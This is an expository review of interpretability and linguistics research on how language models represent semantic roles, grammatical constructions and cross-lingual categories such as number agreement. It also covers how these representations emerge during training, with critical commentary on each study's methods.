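Semantic roles may be easier to find in whole components than in individual neurons. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) studies eight other roles, including instrument, location and time, in models of up to about a billion parameters. It compares sentence beginnings such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which calls for a destination like "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the", which calls for an instrument like "truck". It then estimates how much each connection between attention heads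 and MLP blocks contributes to predicting the right word.

In the four roles that the researchers report most fully, 20 components accounted for about 90% of the estimated contribution in Pythia 1B. However, the researchers had already kept only the 200 strongest connections, which involve 31 to 36 components, so the contribution is less concentrated than it sounds. Different roles relied on largely different components, so there is little sign of a general mechanism for roles. Since the sentences in a pair differ in their preposition, some of these components may process "to" or "with" rather than the role. Rewording the prompts changed the results little for instrument and location, the two roles that the researchers checked.

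### Where and in what form to look

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, searched for agent and patient in several places within the same models, Qwen 3.6 27B and two versions of Gemma 3. Their sentences used pairs of nouns such as "doctor" and "nurse" in four constructions. A classifier had to decide whether one of the two, say the doctor, was the agent. It read either the whole residual stream or a small part of it called the J-space, which other researchers had proposed as a readable summary of what a model is thinking about. The J-space consists of directions that each make one word of the vocabulary more likely. These are the classifier's accuracies, with 50% expected from guessing:

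| What the classifier read | End of sentence, familiar nouns | End of sentence, new nouns | At the noun, new nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98–99% | 28% | 59–64% |
| Random subspace as small as the J-space | 59–64% | below 50% | 58–71% |
| J-space | 57–59% | 32% | 51–52% |

The same models appear to represent agents almost perfectly or not at all, depending on which result is considered. The low scores have different causes. At the end of a sentence about an unfamiliar pair of nouns, the classifier has no information about which noun to classify, so it has no basis for a correct answer. Dawlah and colleagues also attribute the scores below 50% to the test's design.

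Accuracy in the last column is limited because these models read from left to right. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The doctor was treated by the nurse" are identical up to "doctor", so at that word the model can't yet determine the doctor's role. If the noun being classified comes first in half of the sentences, a classifier would have to guess on those and would average only 75% even if it were perfect on the rest. Given that limit, 59% to 64% is modest evidence for a representation of "agent" that doesn't depend on the noun.

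A failed search is evidence only that a category is absent in the form and place the researchers tested. A search for a single noun feature in Llama would fail even though a group of features carries the information. A search for agents by overall similarity in BERT would also fail, although an attention head carries that information. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model has a category, because if they try enough features, places and classifiers, something will usually correlate with it.

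Even a part with little readable role information can affect a model's answers. In the instruction-tuned 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at the noun. The model's accuracy on questions like "Who treated someone?" fell from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions barely lowered it. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles. One possible explanation for Gemma's result is that the researchers chose the ten directions separately for each sentence, whereas a linear classifier can find a role only if it lies along much the same direction in every sentence.

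## Constructions as pairings of form and meaning

In "Joe kicked Bob the ball", Bob receives the ball, although "kick" does not normally mean giving someone something. *Leveraging Lora Fine-Tuning and Knowledge Bases for Construction Identification* (2026) contrasts two explanations. Steven Pinker argued in 1989 that verbs like "kick" have an additional meaning, roughly "cause someone to have something by kicking it". Adele Goldberg argued in 1995 that the pattern itself, a verb followed by two objects, means transfer and supplies the recipient that "kick" lacks.

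Both accounts allow the same sentence, but construction grammar also predicts that a learner will acquire a pattern's form and meaning together, from use, and will still understand the pattern when its verb is unfamiliar.

### Measuring how words constrain each other

Some constructions look alike but differ in meaning. In "It was so big that it fell over", the size causes the fall. In "I was so happy that I was freed", being freed causes the happiness. In "I was so certain that I saw you", neither part causes the other. Only the first construction needs "so", since "I was very happy that I was freed" is grammatical but "It was very big that it fell over" is not.

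Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, used this difference to test RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but trained on about 30 billion words. They hide, or mask, a word and record the probability that the model gives to it, which they call its global affinity. To find out which other words it depends on, they mask a second word as well and measure how much the predictions for the first one change:

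local affinity = JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

P is the model's probability distribution for the first word when only that word is masked, Q is the distribution when both words are masked, and M is the average of P and Q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no words in common.

In "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", the first "that" introduces the reason for the excitement and the second introduces its result. These invented probabilities show the calculation, with all words other than "so" counted together:

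| Masked words | "so" | Any other word | Local affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
| "so" and the first "that" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| "so" and the second "that" | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

In the last row, M is (0.65, 0.35) and the two sums are 0.38 and 0.27, which average about 0.32. The model's prediction of "so" therefore depends much more on the second "that". Rozner and colleagues treat strong constraints like this as signs of a construction.

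In real sentences, the global affinity of "so" was enough to separate the "so big that it fell over" type from the other two in 272 of 277 cases (98.2%). Earlier classifiers, trained on the internal states of other models, were 68% to 87% accurate. The researchers initially found eleven apparent errors, but relabelled three and dropped three as invalid. Checking only the errors can only raise the score, but it would still be about 96% if all eleven were counted.

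They also tested 31 sentences with several "that" clauses. "So" always had its highest affinity with the "that" introducing the result, even in a sentence where this was the fourth of five. The evidence that RoBERTa distinguishes the "happy" type from the "certain" type is weaker. It comes from 40 sentences and relies on five measurements, which the researchers chose from 49 because they differed most between the two types.

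The method also works for patterns with open slots. In sentences like "The more the merrier", RoBERTa almost always predicted a comparative word where the pattern requires one. But high affinity does not always indicate a construction. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", "hammer" makes "hardware" predictable because the two words share a topic. A construction can also have low affinity. The band name "Green Day" is a fixed phrase, but RoBERTa doesn't predict it without a cue such as "band". If the sentence also contains "concert", masking either cue has little effect because the other remains.

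Masking is a causal intervention on the input rather than on the model's internal state. It shows that the prediction of "so" depends on a particular "that", but not how the model computes the prediction. A model that stores "so … that" as a unit could have the same affinities as a model with a general rule linking degree words to result clauses. Rozner and colleagues accept that their results do not favour construction grammar over rival theories.

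### Learning the form without the meaning

RoBERTa was trained on far more language than a child encounters, so Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, repeated the tests on eight models from the BabyLM challenge. The challenge limits training to a child-scale 10 or 100 million words. The table shows results for GPT-BERT, the best model at each size. All values are percentages. The first two rows give the chance that a sentence of the first kind scores above one of the second, so guessing gives 50. The other rows give average global affinities.

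| Test | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So big that it fell over" against the other two types | 85.2 | 93.5 | 99.4 |
| Figurative against literal uses of idioms | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.2 |
| "Let" / "alone" in "let alone" | 45.3 / 53.2 | 94.7 / 94.2 | 98.5 / 99.6 |
| "Much" / "less" in "much less" | 5.9 / 2.6 | 62.3 / 52.2 | 93.5 / 99.1 |
| "At" in "He kicked at the ball" | 10.7 | 19.1 | 43.4 |
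| Nouns in phrases like "book upon book" | 17.7 | 81.3 | 94.4 |

The noun phrases in the last row never occur in the larger GPT-BERT's training text, so the model has learned a general pattern in which the two nouns match. Factors other than the amount of text also matter, because another model trained on 100 million words scored 0.2 on the same test.

The difference between "let alone" and "much less" fits the idea that learners acquire constructions from use. "Much less" appears more often in the training text, 765 times against 439, but only about 100 of those uses have the relevant meaning, as in "He has not been put on trial, much less found guilty". "Let alone" has that meaning almost every time it appears.

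These affinities show knowledge of form. Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, tested form and meaning separately in models they trained on 100 million words. The models scored 88% to 99% on three restrictions on form, such as the rule that "let alone" can't join two full clauses. For meaning, the test was whether they inferred from "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" that the red crate is heavier. They scored 4.9%, compared with 25% for guessing and 94% for GPT-4.1. A preference for follow-up sentences that name the colours in the same order would make every answer wrong, which may explain the below-chance score.

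The researchers then removed "let alone" and three similar phrases from the training text. New models still scored 92% to 98% on form, so they must have learned the restrictions from other sentences. But when the researchers removed every sentence containing "let", or every sentence containing "alone", scores on two of the three restrictions fell below 8%. The models apparently rely on what they have learned about the separate words. These results don't fit the prediction that models learn form and meaning together, at least for a rare construction in models of this size.

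Larger models do better on meaning, but familiar words may help them. In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) asked models questions such as who received the gift in "Anna bought Tom a gift". GPT-5 was accurate on most of the nine constructions tested. Oba and Sugawara also replaced the content words in four constructions with made-up ones, following a 2006 experiment in which people interpreted sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". They tested only Llama 3.1 70B this way, and its scores fell sharply but stayed slightly above chance. This model therefore gets some meaning from the pattern alone, but much less than Goldberg's account would lead us to expect.

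### Argument structure constructions in BERT

Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, looked inside a model. They collected 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four constructions:

- Ditransitive: "She gave him a book"
- Caused motion: "He pushed the cart into the garage"
- Resultative: "She painted the wall red"
- *Way* construction: "He fought his way to the top"

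They first measured how well BERT's representations of whole sentences separate into the four groups. Separation was greatest in layer 4 of 12, where the measure reached −0.072. Zero means no separation and, on the measure's usual scale, −1 means perfect separation, so the groups still overlapped heavily. Probes, however, identified the construction correctly more than 90% of the time from layer 2 on, whether they were given the representation of the subject, the verb, the object or a determiner. In layer 1, they did no better than chance (25%).

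Liu and Wu also compared how much attention each word receives in different constructions:

score = (difference between the two average amounts)² / (sum of the two variances)

If objects receive an average of 0.9 in one construction and 0.5 in another, with a variance of 0.04 in each, the score is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. Objects scored highest, especially in layers 4 to 7, and verbs scored second highest.

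All of these results are correlational, and surface differences could explain many of them. The object in the *way* construction is always "way", and resultatives in this collection end in an adjective. The chance-level result in layer 1 is also puzzling, because a probe that reads the object could reach 50% accuracy by identifying every *way* sentence from that one word and guessing among the other three constructions.

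The attention scores are no evidence that BERT identifies constructions by attending to objects. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, show why by testing four attention heads in GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences like "The flower by the bed is …", they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed". They measured whether GPT-2 still preferred a continuation that suits the flower, such as "blooming", on a scale where 1 means it treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means it treats "bed" as the subject. The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. On this measure, redirecting these heads did not have a reliably larger effect than redirecting four random heads, but it did on a second measure that used all possible next words.

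### Constructions that only models appear to have

The studies so far began with constructions that linguists had already described, so they could not find any that only a model has. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, looked for such constructions by trying to divide categories that linguists consider uniform. They took 100 sentences from each of five clause types, including passives and ditransitives.

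In the first experiment, Dunn and Eida invented names such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction". They gave GPT-4 a name, an example and six sentences of the same clause type, and told it to pick the three that were instances of the construction. GPT-4 nearly always complied, and its groupings were 90% to 95% consistent across prompts. They conclude that GPT-4 had hallucinated constructions, because they could see no grammatical difference between the groups.

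The consistency figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of 100 prompts draws six sentences at random from a pool of 100, about 86% of the pairs that appear together do so only once, which makes them consistent automatically. If the score includes these pairs, picking sentences at random would also give about 94% or more. A second analysis, which sorted the sentences into two clusters, is better evidence that GPT-4's choices follow some pattern, but the pattern need not be grammatical. The prompt also assumed that the construction existed.

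In the second experiment, k-means clustering split each clause type into two clusters, using Pythia 1.4B's representations of the sentences. A classifier then learned to predict the cluster from the same representations. It scored 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for telling the five real clause types apart. But k-means with two clusters always draws a straight boundary, which this kind of classifier finds easily, so the high scores are weak evidence about Pythia.

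Neither experiment shows that the models have an alien category. But Dunn and Eida also conclude, correctly, that a method can't support a linguist's construction if it appears to confirm an arbitrary division too. To be convincing, an alien category would have to separate new sentences, and changing it would have to affect the model's predictions.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, offer a more promising way to search. They split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into small pieces, only a few of which are needed for each input. Removing the others, in any combination, has little effect on the output. Two of these pieces together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". Linguists already know this pattern, but the method could also find unfamiliar ones because it does not require anyone to propose a pattern in advance.

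### The missing intervention

The evidence is stronger for learning from use than for the pairing of form and meaning. Usage-based linguists can cite the results on "much less" and the effects of frequency and animacy on filler-gap transfer. But the affinity results are also compatible with abstract rules, and the small models learned the form of "let alone" without its meaning. The filler-gap interventions don't settle whether models pair form with meaning, because they tested predictions of the next word rather than interpretations of the sentence.

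An interchange intervention could test meaning directly. "Anna found Tom the book" and "Anna found Tom and the book" differ by one word, but Tom gets the book only in the first. Researchers could use DAS to learn a direction at "book" from such pairs with several verbs, and measure whether the model continues "The one who now had the book was" with "Tom" or "Anna". They could then apply the same direction to a sentence with a made-up verb, such as "Anna blicked Tom and the book".

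If the exchange also made "Tom" more likely there, the direction would represent transfer independently of any known verb, as Goldberg's account predicts. If the exchange worked only for the verbs used in training, Pinker's account would fit better. Success with made-up verbs would not be decisive, because a model could also infer from the two objects that "blick" is a verb of giving.

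## The same grammatical category in different languages

A made-up verb stops a model from relying on one familiar word, while switching languages replaces nearly all the words at once. The English "The men near the cabinet are" and the Bulgarian "Мъжете до масата са" ("The men by the table are") share no words or letters, but in both the verb agrees with a plural subject. If a direction learned from English agreement also changes which verb form a model predicts in Bulgarian, the direction can't depend on the words "men" and "are". It might still depend on links between translations or on an internal conversion to English, which need separate tests.

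### Features shared by 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features across treebanks in 23 languages. They used Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for these languages. For each language and each property, such as plural number or past tense, they listed the 32 features that most influenced a probe.

The lists of the most influential features for the same property in different languages overlapped by up to 50%, meaning that half of all the features on the two lists appeared on both. Two lists of 32 features overlap by that much when they share about 21. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark gender. Overlap was similar in the two models, so training on mostly English text did not prevent sharing.

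The researchers then removed features and measured the probes' accuracy. They called a feature multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. In Llama 3, removing all the multilingual features lowered average accuracy to 61%, and removing only the quarter they ranked as most multilingual lowered it to 64%. They conclude that a few widely shared features explain most of what the probes do. But their ranking also counted how strongly each feature affected the probes, so we would expect the top quarter to matter most even if the number of languages were irrelevant.

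Some of the shared features are also not specific to one grammatical property. Pairs of different values, such as masculine gender and past tense, shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features, but singular and masculine shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many words, such as French "il" ("he"), mark both. A feature for "masculine singular" would count as a shared representation of both number and gender, although it matches neither category.

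These effects were all measured on probes, and the researchers noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had less effect on what the model wrote. The translation experiment tested the model's own output. Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish while the researchers held one multilingual feature, such as one for past tense, at a multiple of its highest normal value. They then gave the translations to the unaltered model and used the probes to check which properties had changed, with 64 examples per setting.

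Changing one feature was often enough to change the intended property, and it rarely changed others, but for some properties it often failed. Some of the altered translations were gibberish. The experiment shows that the same feature can control grammar in several languages. It is weaker evidence that the feature normally does so, because the researchers chose the features by hand, tuned their values for each property and language, and used values outside the range found in ordinary text.

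Another limitation is that the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent features specific to other languages weakly or lose them. Brinkmann and colleagues measured how well Llama 3 predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its middle-layer state. On a scale from 0% (the state set to zero) to 100% (the original state), the model scored 93% in English and 81% in Chinese. If the part missing from the Chinese reconstruction includes features specific to Chinese, the overlap between languages looks larger than it is.

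### Directions that transfer

The multilingual study by Boguraev and colleagues avoids this problem by using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction from each language's own sentences. It covers eleven European languages, Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, though not every phenomenon exists in a comparable form in all fifteen.

| Phenomenon | Languages | English example | Bulgarian example |
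|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | The man/men near the cabinet → is/are | Мъжът/Мъжете до масата → е/са |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | James/Mary lied because → he/she | Иван/Мария вика защото → той/тя |
| Filler-gap dependency | 7 | I know that/what she saw → the/. | Знам, че/какво тя видя → него/. |

Two of the four models, mGPT and Tiny Aya, were trained on text from more than 60 languages. The other two are the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, trained on general web text. The researchers learned directions at three positions in each sentence and tested each one in every other language. Average transfer was significantly higher than it was for unrelated phenomena or random labels at every position, for all three phenomena and in all four models.

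The filler-gap result held up less well than the agreement result when tested with new continuations, and it has a further weakness. In the English, Bulgarian, French, Italian and Russian versions, a full stop follows the gap, and the new continuation is a comma. A direction that made punctuation more likely could therefore transfer between these languages without representing a filler. German and Dutch provide a better test because the verb comes at the end of the clause, so after "Ich weiß, was sie" ("I know what she") the model has to predict "sah" ("saw") instead of a full stop. Separate scores for transfer into these two languages would show how much of the effect depends on punctuation.

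### Grammatical similarity and language family

Transfer was stronger between some languages than others. To find out why, Boguraev and colleagues used a database that describes each language's syntax as a list of numbers, which record properties such as whether the verb comes before the object. They measured the typological distance between two languages, meaning how different their grammars are, as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists:

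distance = 1 − (A·B) / (length of A × length of B)

Suppose the lists had only four entries, with A = (1, 1, 0, 1) and B = (1, 1, 1, 0). The product A·B is 2 and each list has a length of √3, so the distance is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Two identical lists have a distance of 0.

A regression then estimated how the highest log-odds effect over all layers changes with distance. All nine coefficients were negative and statistically significant:

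| Phenomenon | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.58 (subject) | −0.56 (preposition) | −0.43 (second noun) |
| Pronoun gender | −0.46 (name) | −0.32 (verb) | −0.50 ("because") |
| Filler-gap dependency | −0.54 (filler) | −0.78 (subject) | −1.04 (verb) |

The coefficient of −0.58 means that, in a model of average size, a pair of languages one standard deviation farther apart than another scores 0.58 lower on average. Since the score is a natural logarithm, the factor by which the exchange multiplies the odds is about 0.56 times as large for the more distant pair. At the filler-gap verb, it is about 0.35 times as large.

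That last coefficient is the least reliable. German and Dutch have no verb at that position, which leaves five languages. If the regression includes each language paired with itself, at a distance of zero, those pairs are a fifth of the data for that position. A direction works best in the language it came from, and the difference was especially large for filler-gap sentences. The coefficient could therefore be strongly negative even if distance had no effect between different languages. Repeating the regression without these pairs would show whether they explain the coefficient.

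Language family explained much less. Transfer within families such as Romance and Slavic was significantly higher than transfer across all languages in only 13 of 36 comparisons, none of them for filler-gap sentences. The researchers also scored how closely languages from the same family grouped together by their patterns of transfer. A score of 1 means tight family groups, and a negative score means that languages are closer to other families than to their own. Of the 36 scores, 15 were negative and only one was above 0.4.

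They found that languages which gave a lot of transfer also tended to receive a lot. They call these languages hubs, and a language's hub score is the average of the transfer it gives and receives. They had expected instead that languages with more training text would give more transfer and those with less would receive more, as they had suggested for common and rare English constructions. They could check this only in mGPT, the one model with public training data.

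| Correlation | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Filler-gap dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer given and transfer received | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Hub score and typological centrality | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hub score and amount of training text | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

A typologically central language has a grammar close, on average, to those of the other languages in the sample. These correlations cover only 7 to 13 languages, and with seven, even a correlation of 0.75 is of borderline statistical significance. For pronoun gender, the amount of training text predicts the hub score nearly as well as centrality does. The finding about hubs also adds little to the finding about distance, because if transfer falls with distance, there must be more transfer to and from a language that is close to most of the others. Which languages are central also depends on the sample, which is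 mostly European.

### The same pattern in units and attention heads

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar link to grammar with their unit overlap method. For each of 90 languages, they located the 1% of units in Gemma 3 4B that respond most to subject-verb number agreement. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 71.8% of these units, while some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, shared none. Across 1,586 usable pairs from 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, overlap rose with syntactic similarity.

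English shared an average of 10.0% of its units with Russian and 2.2% with Chinese across different types of agreement, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Even the Russian figure is lower than the overlap between different types of agreement within English, so many of the units are specific to one language. The Chinese figure may be low partly because Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects and some of the Chinese tests concern classifiers, words that stand between a number and a noun and have to suit the noun's meaning. The researchers did not remove one language's units and then test the model on another language.

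In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across 29 languages and six models. Their prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. They patched one head at a time and mapped the heads' effects for each language. The maps for the 24 languages whose verbs change in the tested forms had an average correlation of 0.59 with one another. They were less similar to the maps for Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs don't change for person or number.

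English is in between, because its verb changes in "he speaks" but not in "you speak". In all six models, the English map resembled those of the 24 languages more when the verb had to change. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models use the same heads across languages when the languages require the same grammatical operation. Part of the result could have a simpler explanation, because when the verb stays the same, both prompts have the same correct answer, so patching has little to restore and the map may be mostly noise. The prompts also name the task, so the shared heads may help complete verb tables but not do the same work in ordinary sentences.

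Together, the three studies make it unlikely that models learn agreement separately for each language. They are also evidence against a single mechanism that works equally well in every language. Boguraev and colleagues suggest testing whether bilingual speakers show stronger priming between two languages when models show more transfer between them.

### Are the words merely translations of each other?

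Because the templates in the multilingual study are close translations, a direction might rely on links between words such as "men" and "мъжете". Boguraev and colleagues reply that transfer depends on grammatical similarity, but this does not rule out the possibility, because grammatically similar languages also tend to have similar words. In their data, typological distance correlates with the number of tokens two languages share and with their proportion of cognates, words of common origin such as English "night" and German "Nacht".

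Meaning is an even simpler explanation for pronoun gender. The sentences use people's names, so a model that represents whether the person is male or female could choose between "he" and "she", or their Bulgarian equivalents, without a grammatical category of gender.

Words with the same meaning but different grammar would be a better test. English "money" is singular, as in "the money is", but the Bulgarian word is plural, as in "парите са". A direction for grammatical number should place the two words at opposite ends, while one that relies on translation or meaning should place them close together. Researchers could learn a number direction from ordinary English nouns, measure where each word falls along it, and check whether moving the model's representation of "парите" toward the singular end makes the model predict a singular verb.

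### Shared tokens

Languages with different alphabets can still share tokens, since English and Bulgarian texts both contain digits, punctuation and foreign names. Boguraev and colleagues found more transfer than in the control between languages with different scripts, and consider this evidence that shared tokens do not fully explain transfer. Experiments that control the vocabulary suggest that shared tokens are still important.

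*False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on English and one other language, renumbering tokens so that the two languages shared all, some or none of the tokens they would normally share. The models were then trained in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the Spanish version of the task, accuracy was 75% when the languages shared all of these tokens and 43% when they shared none, compared with 33% for guessing. Sharing tokens with similar meanings in both languages helped most.

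Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested a grammatical rule in the same way. They first trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small on one language, including sentences in which a noun separates the subject from its verb, which can show that the verb doesn't agree with the nearest noun. They then trained it on English text without such sentences, and tested agreement in English. The table shows how many percentage points the sentences in the first language added to accuracy:

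| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | No tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| German | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The top right figure is the most striking because the model barely reused the rule even though the second "language" was also English, with the same grammar but new token numbers. Sharing 1,000 tokens between the two versions restored this reuse.

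These results concern how a model comes to reuse a rule, and they don't show that the resulting representation depends on the shared tokens. A category could start from a few shared words and later extend to words that the languages don't share. The effects are small (the best accuracy was about 61%, where guessing gives 50%). Yamaguchi and colleagues also froze the transformer layers during the second stage, so the model could adapt to the new tokens only through its word vectors. This may make shared tokens look more important than they are in ordinary multilingual training.

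### Does the model convert everything to English?

A model trained mostly on English might convert other languages into an English-like form and then apply English grammar. If so, a direction would transfer between languages, but the category it represents would be an English one. Researchers often check for this conversion by computing next-word probabilities from a middle layer's state, as the model normally does from its last layer.

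*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examines Llama 3 8B as it translates the German for "the red apple" into French. Before the French word appears, the middle layers favour the English word "apple" over "red". This matches the word order of the French "pomme rouge", where the noun comes first, rather than that of the English phrase. The predicted word is English but its position already follows French grammar, so the model isn't simply building an English sentence and then translating it.

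Patching can also change word order without changing the language. In one example, the base prompt called for "green car" in French, where the noun comes first, and the source prompt called for "red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first. Patching layer 14 changed the predicted word from "voiture" ("car") to "verte" ("green"), so the model was using Dutch word order but still writing French. Patching layer 17 produced the Dutch word for "green", and the colour did not change to red until layer 19. On average, the effect on word order alone was modest, and in mGPT it was negligible.

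mGPT, whose training text has no dominant language, also showed no sign of English words in its middle layers. Since Boguraev and colleagues found transfer in mGPT as well, transfer doesn't seem to require a conversion to English. Even where English words do appear, they may partly reflect the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same internal states in three ways. Direct conversion to next-word probabilities gave considerable weight to English, while the other two methods favoured the languages in the task.

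The Llama models may still rely on English more than mGPT does. Running the hub analysis on them would help test this. If other languages pass through an English-like form, English should give and receive more transfer than its typological position predicts.

### A direction can transfer without being the whole category

Successful transfer doesn't show that two languages divide a category in the same way. Arabic has a dual as well as a singular and a plural. Its verbs agree with their subjects in number, as *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021) explains. "The boy writes" is "al-waladu yaktubu", "the two boys write" is "al-waladāni yaktubāni", and "the boys write" is "al-awlādu yaktubūna".

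Suppose a model represents Arabic number with two perpendicular directions, and the first is also its English number direction:

| Subject | Position along the English direction | Position along the second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | −1 | 0 |
| Dual | 1 | −1 |
| Plural | 1 | 1 |

Exchanging the English direction from a plural source into a singular base changes the state from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The new state is evidence against a singular verb but doesn't indicate whether the verb should be dual or plural. The log-odds effect compares only the singular and plural forms, so it could still be high, and the direction would appear to transfer well. Exchanging it between dual and plural sentences would change nothing, because both have the value 1 along it. The direction distinguishes one from more than one, which covers English number but not the Arabic distinction between dual and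 plural.

Another model might place singular, dual and plural at −1, 0 and 1 along a single direction, which could control all three forms. Researchers could tell the two models apart by swapping the values in each of the three pairs and recording the probability of each verb form. Brinkmann and colleagues include Arabic, which the multilingual study does not, but finding the same features on the English and Arabic lists would not show whether those features distinguish the dual from the plural.

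Grammatical gender also differs between languages, since French nouns are masculine or feminine and German adds neuter. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) cites evidence that similar gender categories matter more than common ancestry for how well gender information transfers between languages. A direction learned from French nouns might separate masculine from feminine nouns in German but fail to identify neuter ones.

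## How shared categories form during training

A model that uses the same mechanism for questions and clefts could have developed it in two ways. It could have learned a separate mechanism for each construction and later merged them, or it could have learned something general first and then applied it to particular constructions and words. Researchers disagree in a similar way about how children learn language. On the exemplar-first view, children store the sentences they hear and slowly generalise from them. On the abstraction-first view, they form broad classes early and learn the peculiarities of individual words later. The order of learning is easier to study in models because some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

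### Adding examples of one construction

An older approach was to change the training text. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* retrained an LSTM after adding 864 sentences to the roughly three million in its usual training text. Half of the added sentences were clefts, and half were similar sentences without a gap.

The original network already linked fillers to gaps in clefts, embedded questions and sentences like "These snacks are tough to buy here", but not in topicalizations. Training on extra clefts did not change this, and it made the network worse at recognising islands in the "tough" sentences. Recognition of islands in embedded questions may have improved, but that test set was small. When trained on extra topicalizations instead, the network learned to predict a gap after a fronted phrase, but it did not learn that an object is unlikely there.

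The study concludes that the network learned each construction separately. The evidence is limited because the added sentences were only 0.03% of the total, and the network had little room to improve on three of the four constructions. It had room to improve on topicalization but failed to master it even with direct examples, so its failure to learn topicalization from clefts is only weak evidence that it learns the two separately.

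### Questions and topicalization at 19 checkpoints

Desai and Nair looked for sharing inside a model the size of GPT-2 Small, trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They applied distributed alignment search (DAS) at 19 checkpoints, from 1 million to 100 million training tokens. They compared main-clause questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which is almost absent from it.

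For directions learned from questions and tested on new questions, the highest log-odds effect rose from about 0.8 at 1 million tokens to 3 at 10 million, and passed 8 at around 50 million. These are the scores at 100 million:

| Direction learned from | Effect on questions | Effect on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Dividing each transfer score by the effect of the target construction's own direction gives the share that carries over:

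- questions to topicalization: 6.21 / 9.79 = 63%
- topicalization to questions: 7.82 / 10.56 = 74%

All four effects grew together. If the model had learned two separate mechanisms and then merged them, transfer should have stayed near zero at first and later caught up with the effects within a construction. But there is no sign that this gap closed. Effects within a construction exceeded transfer by an average of 1.33 over all checkpoints, and by about 3.2 at 100 million tokens.

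Based on the source and sink network in larger models, Desai and Nair expected more transfer from questions, the common construction, to topicalization, the rare one, but they found the opposite. They suggest that the model developed features specific to questions but had to rely on more general ones for topicalization. If so, the model may still have learned topicalization partly from questions. A direction learned from topicalization would then contain mostly the shared features, which also work in questions, while a direction learned from questions would include features that topicalization lacks. Stronger transfer from one construction to another is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the second from the first.

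The asymmetry may also be temporary. Training continued with nine more passes through the same text, and Desai and Nair report that the two transfer effects came to overlap. (The caption of one of their plots describes the asymmetry as persisting, so this is uncertain.)

The evidence for sharing has weaknesses too. A punctuation mark follows the gap in both constructions, so the directions may merely make punctuation more likely. The study lacks the transitivity control that would show whether they do. Desai and Nair also chose their DAS settings based on what worked for questions at 100 million tokens, so their results may understate the effects at earlier checkpoints.

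### Rare constructions take longer

Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching on six checkpoints of Pythia 1B. Scores in the residual stream were close to their final level by step 4,000 for embedded questions but still short of it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts. Scores in the attention heads settled sooner, again with embedded questions before pseudo-clefts. In both constructions, the early layers improved before the later ones.

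Kumon and Yanaka estimate that embedded questions are about fifteen times as common as pseudo-clefts, while counts by Boguraev and colleagues imply about fifty times. The more common construction developed faster. Both constructions ended up with the same mechanism, and their scores rose steadily. This looks more like the rare construction slowly joining a mechanism than two complete mechanisms merging. Measuring transfer between the two constructions at each checkpoint would test this.

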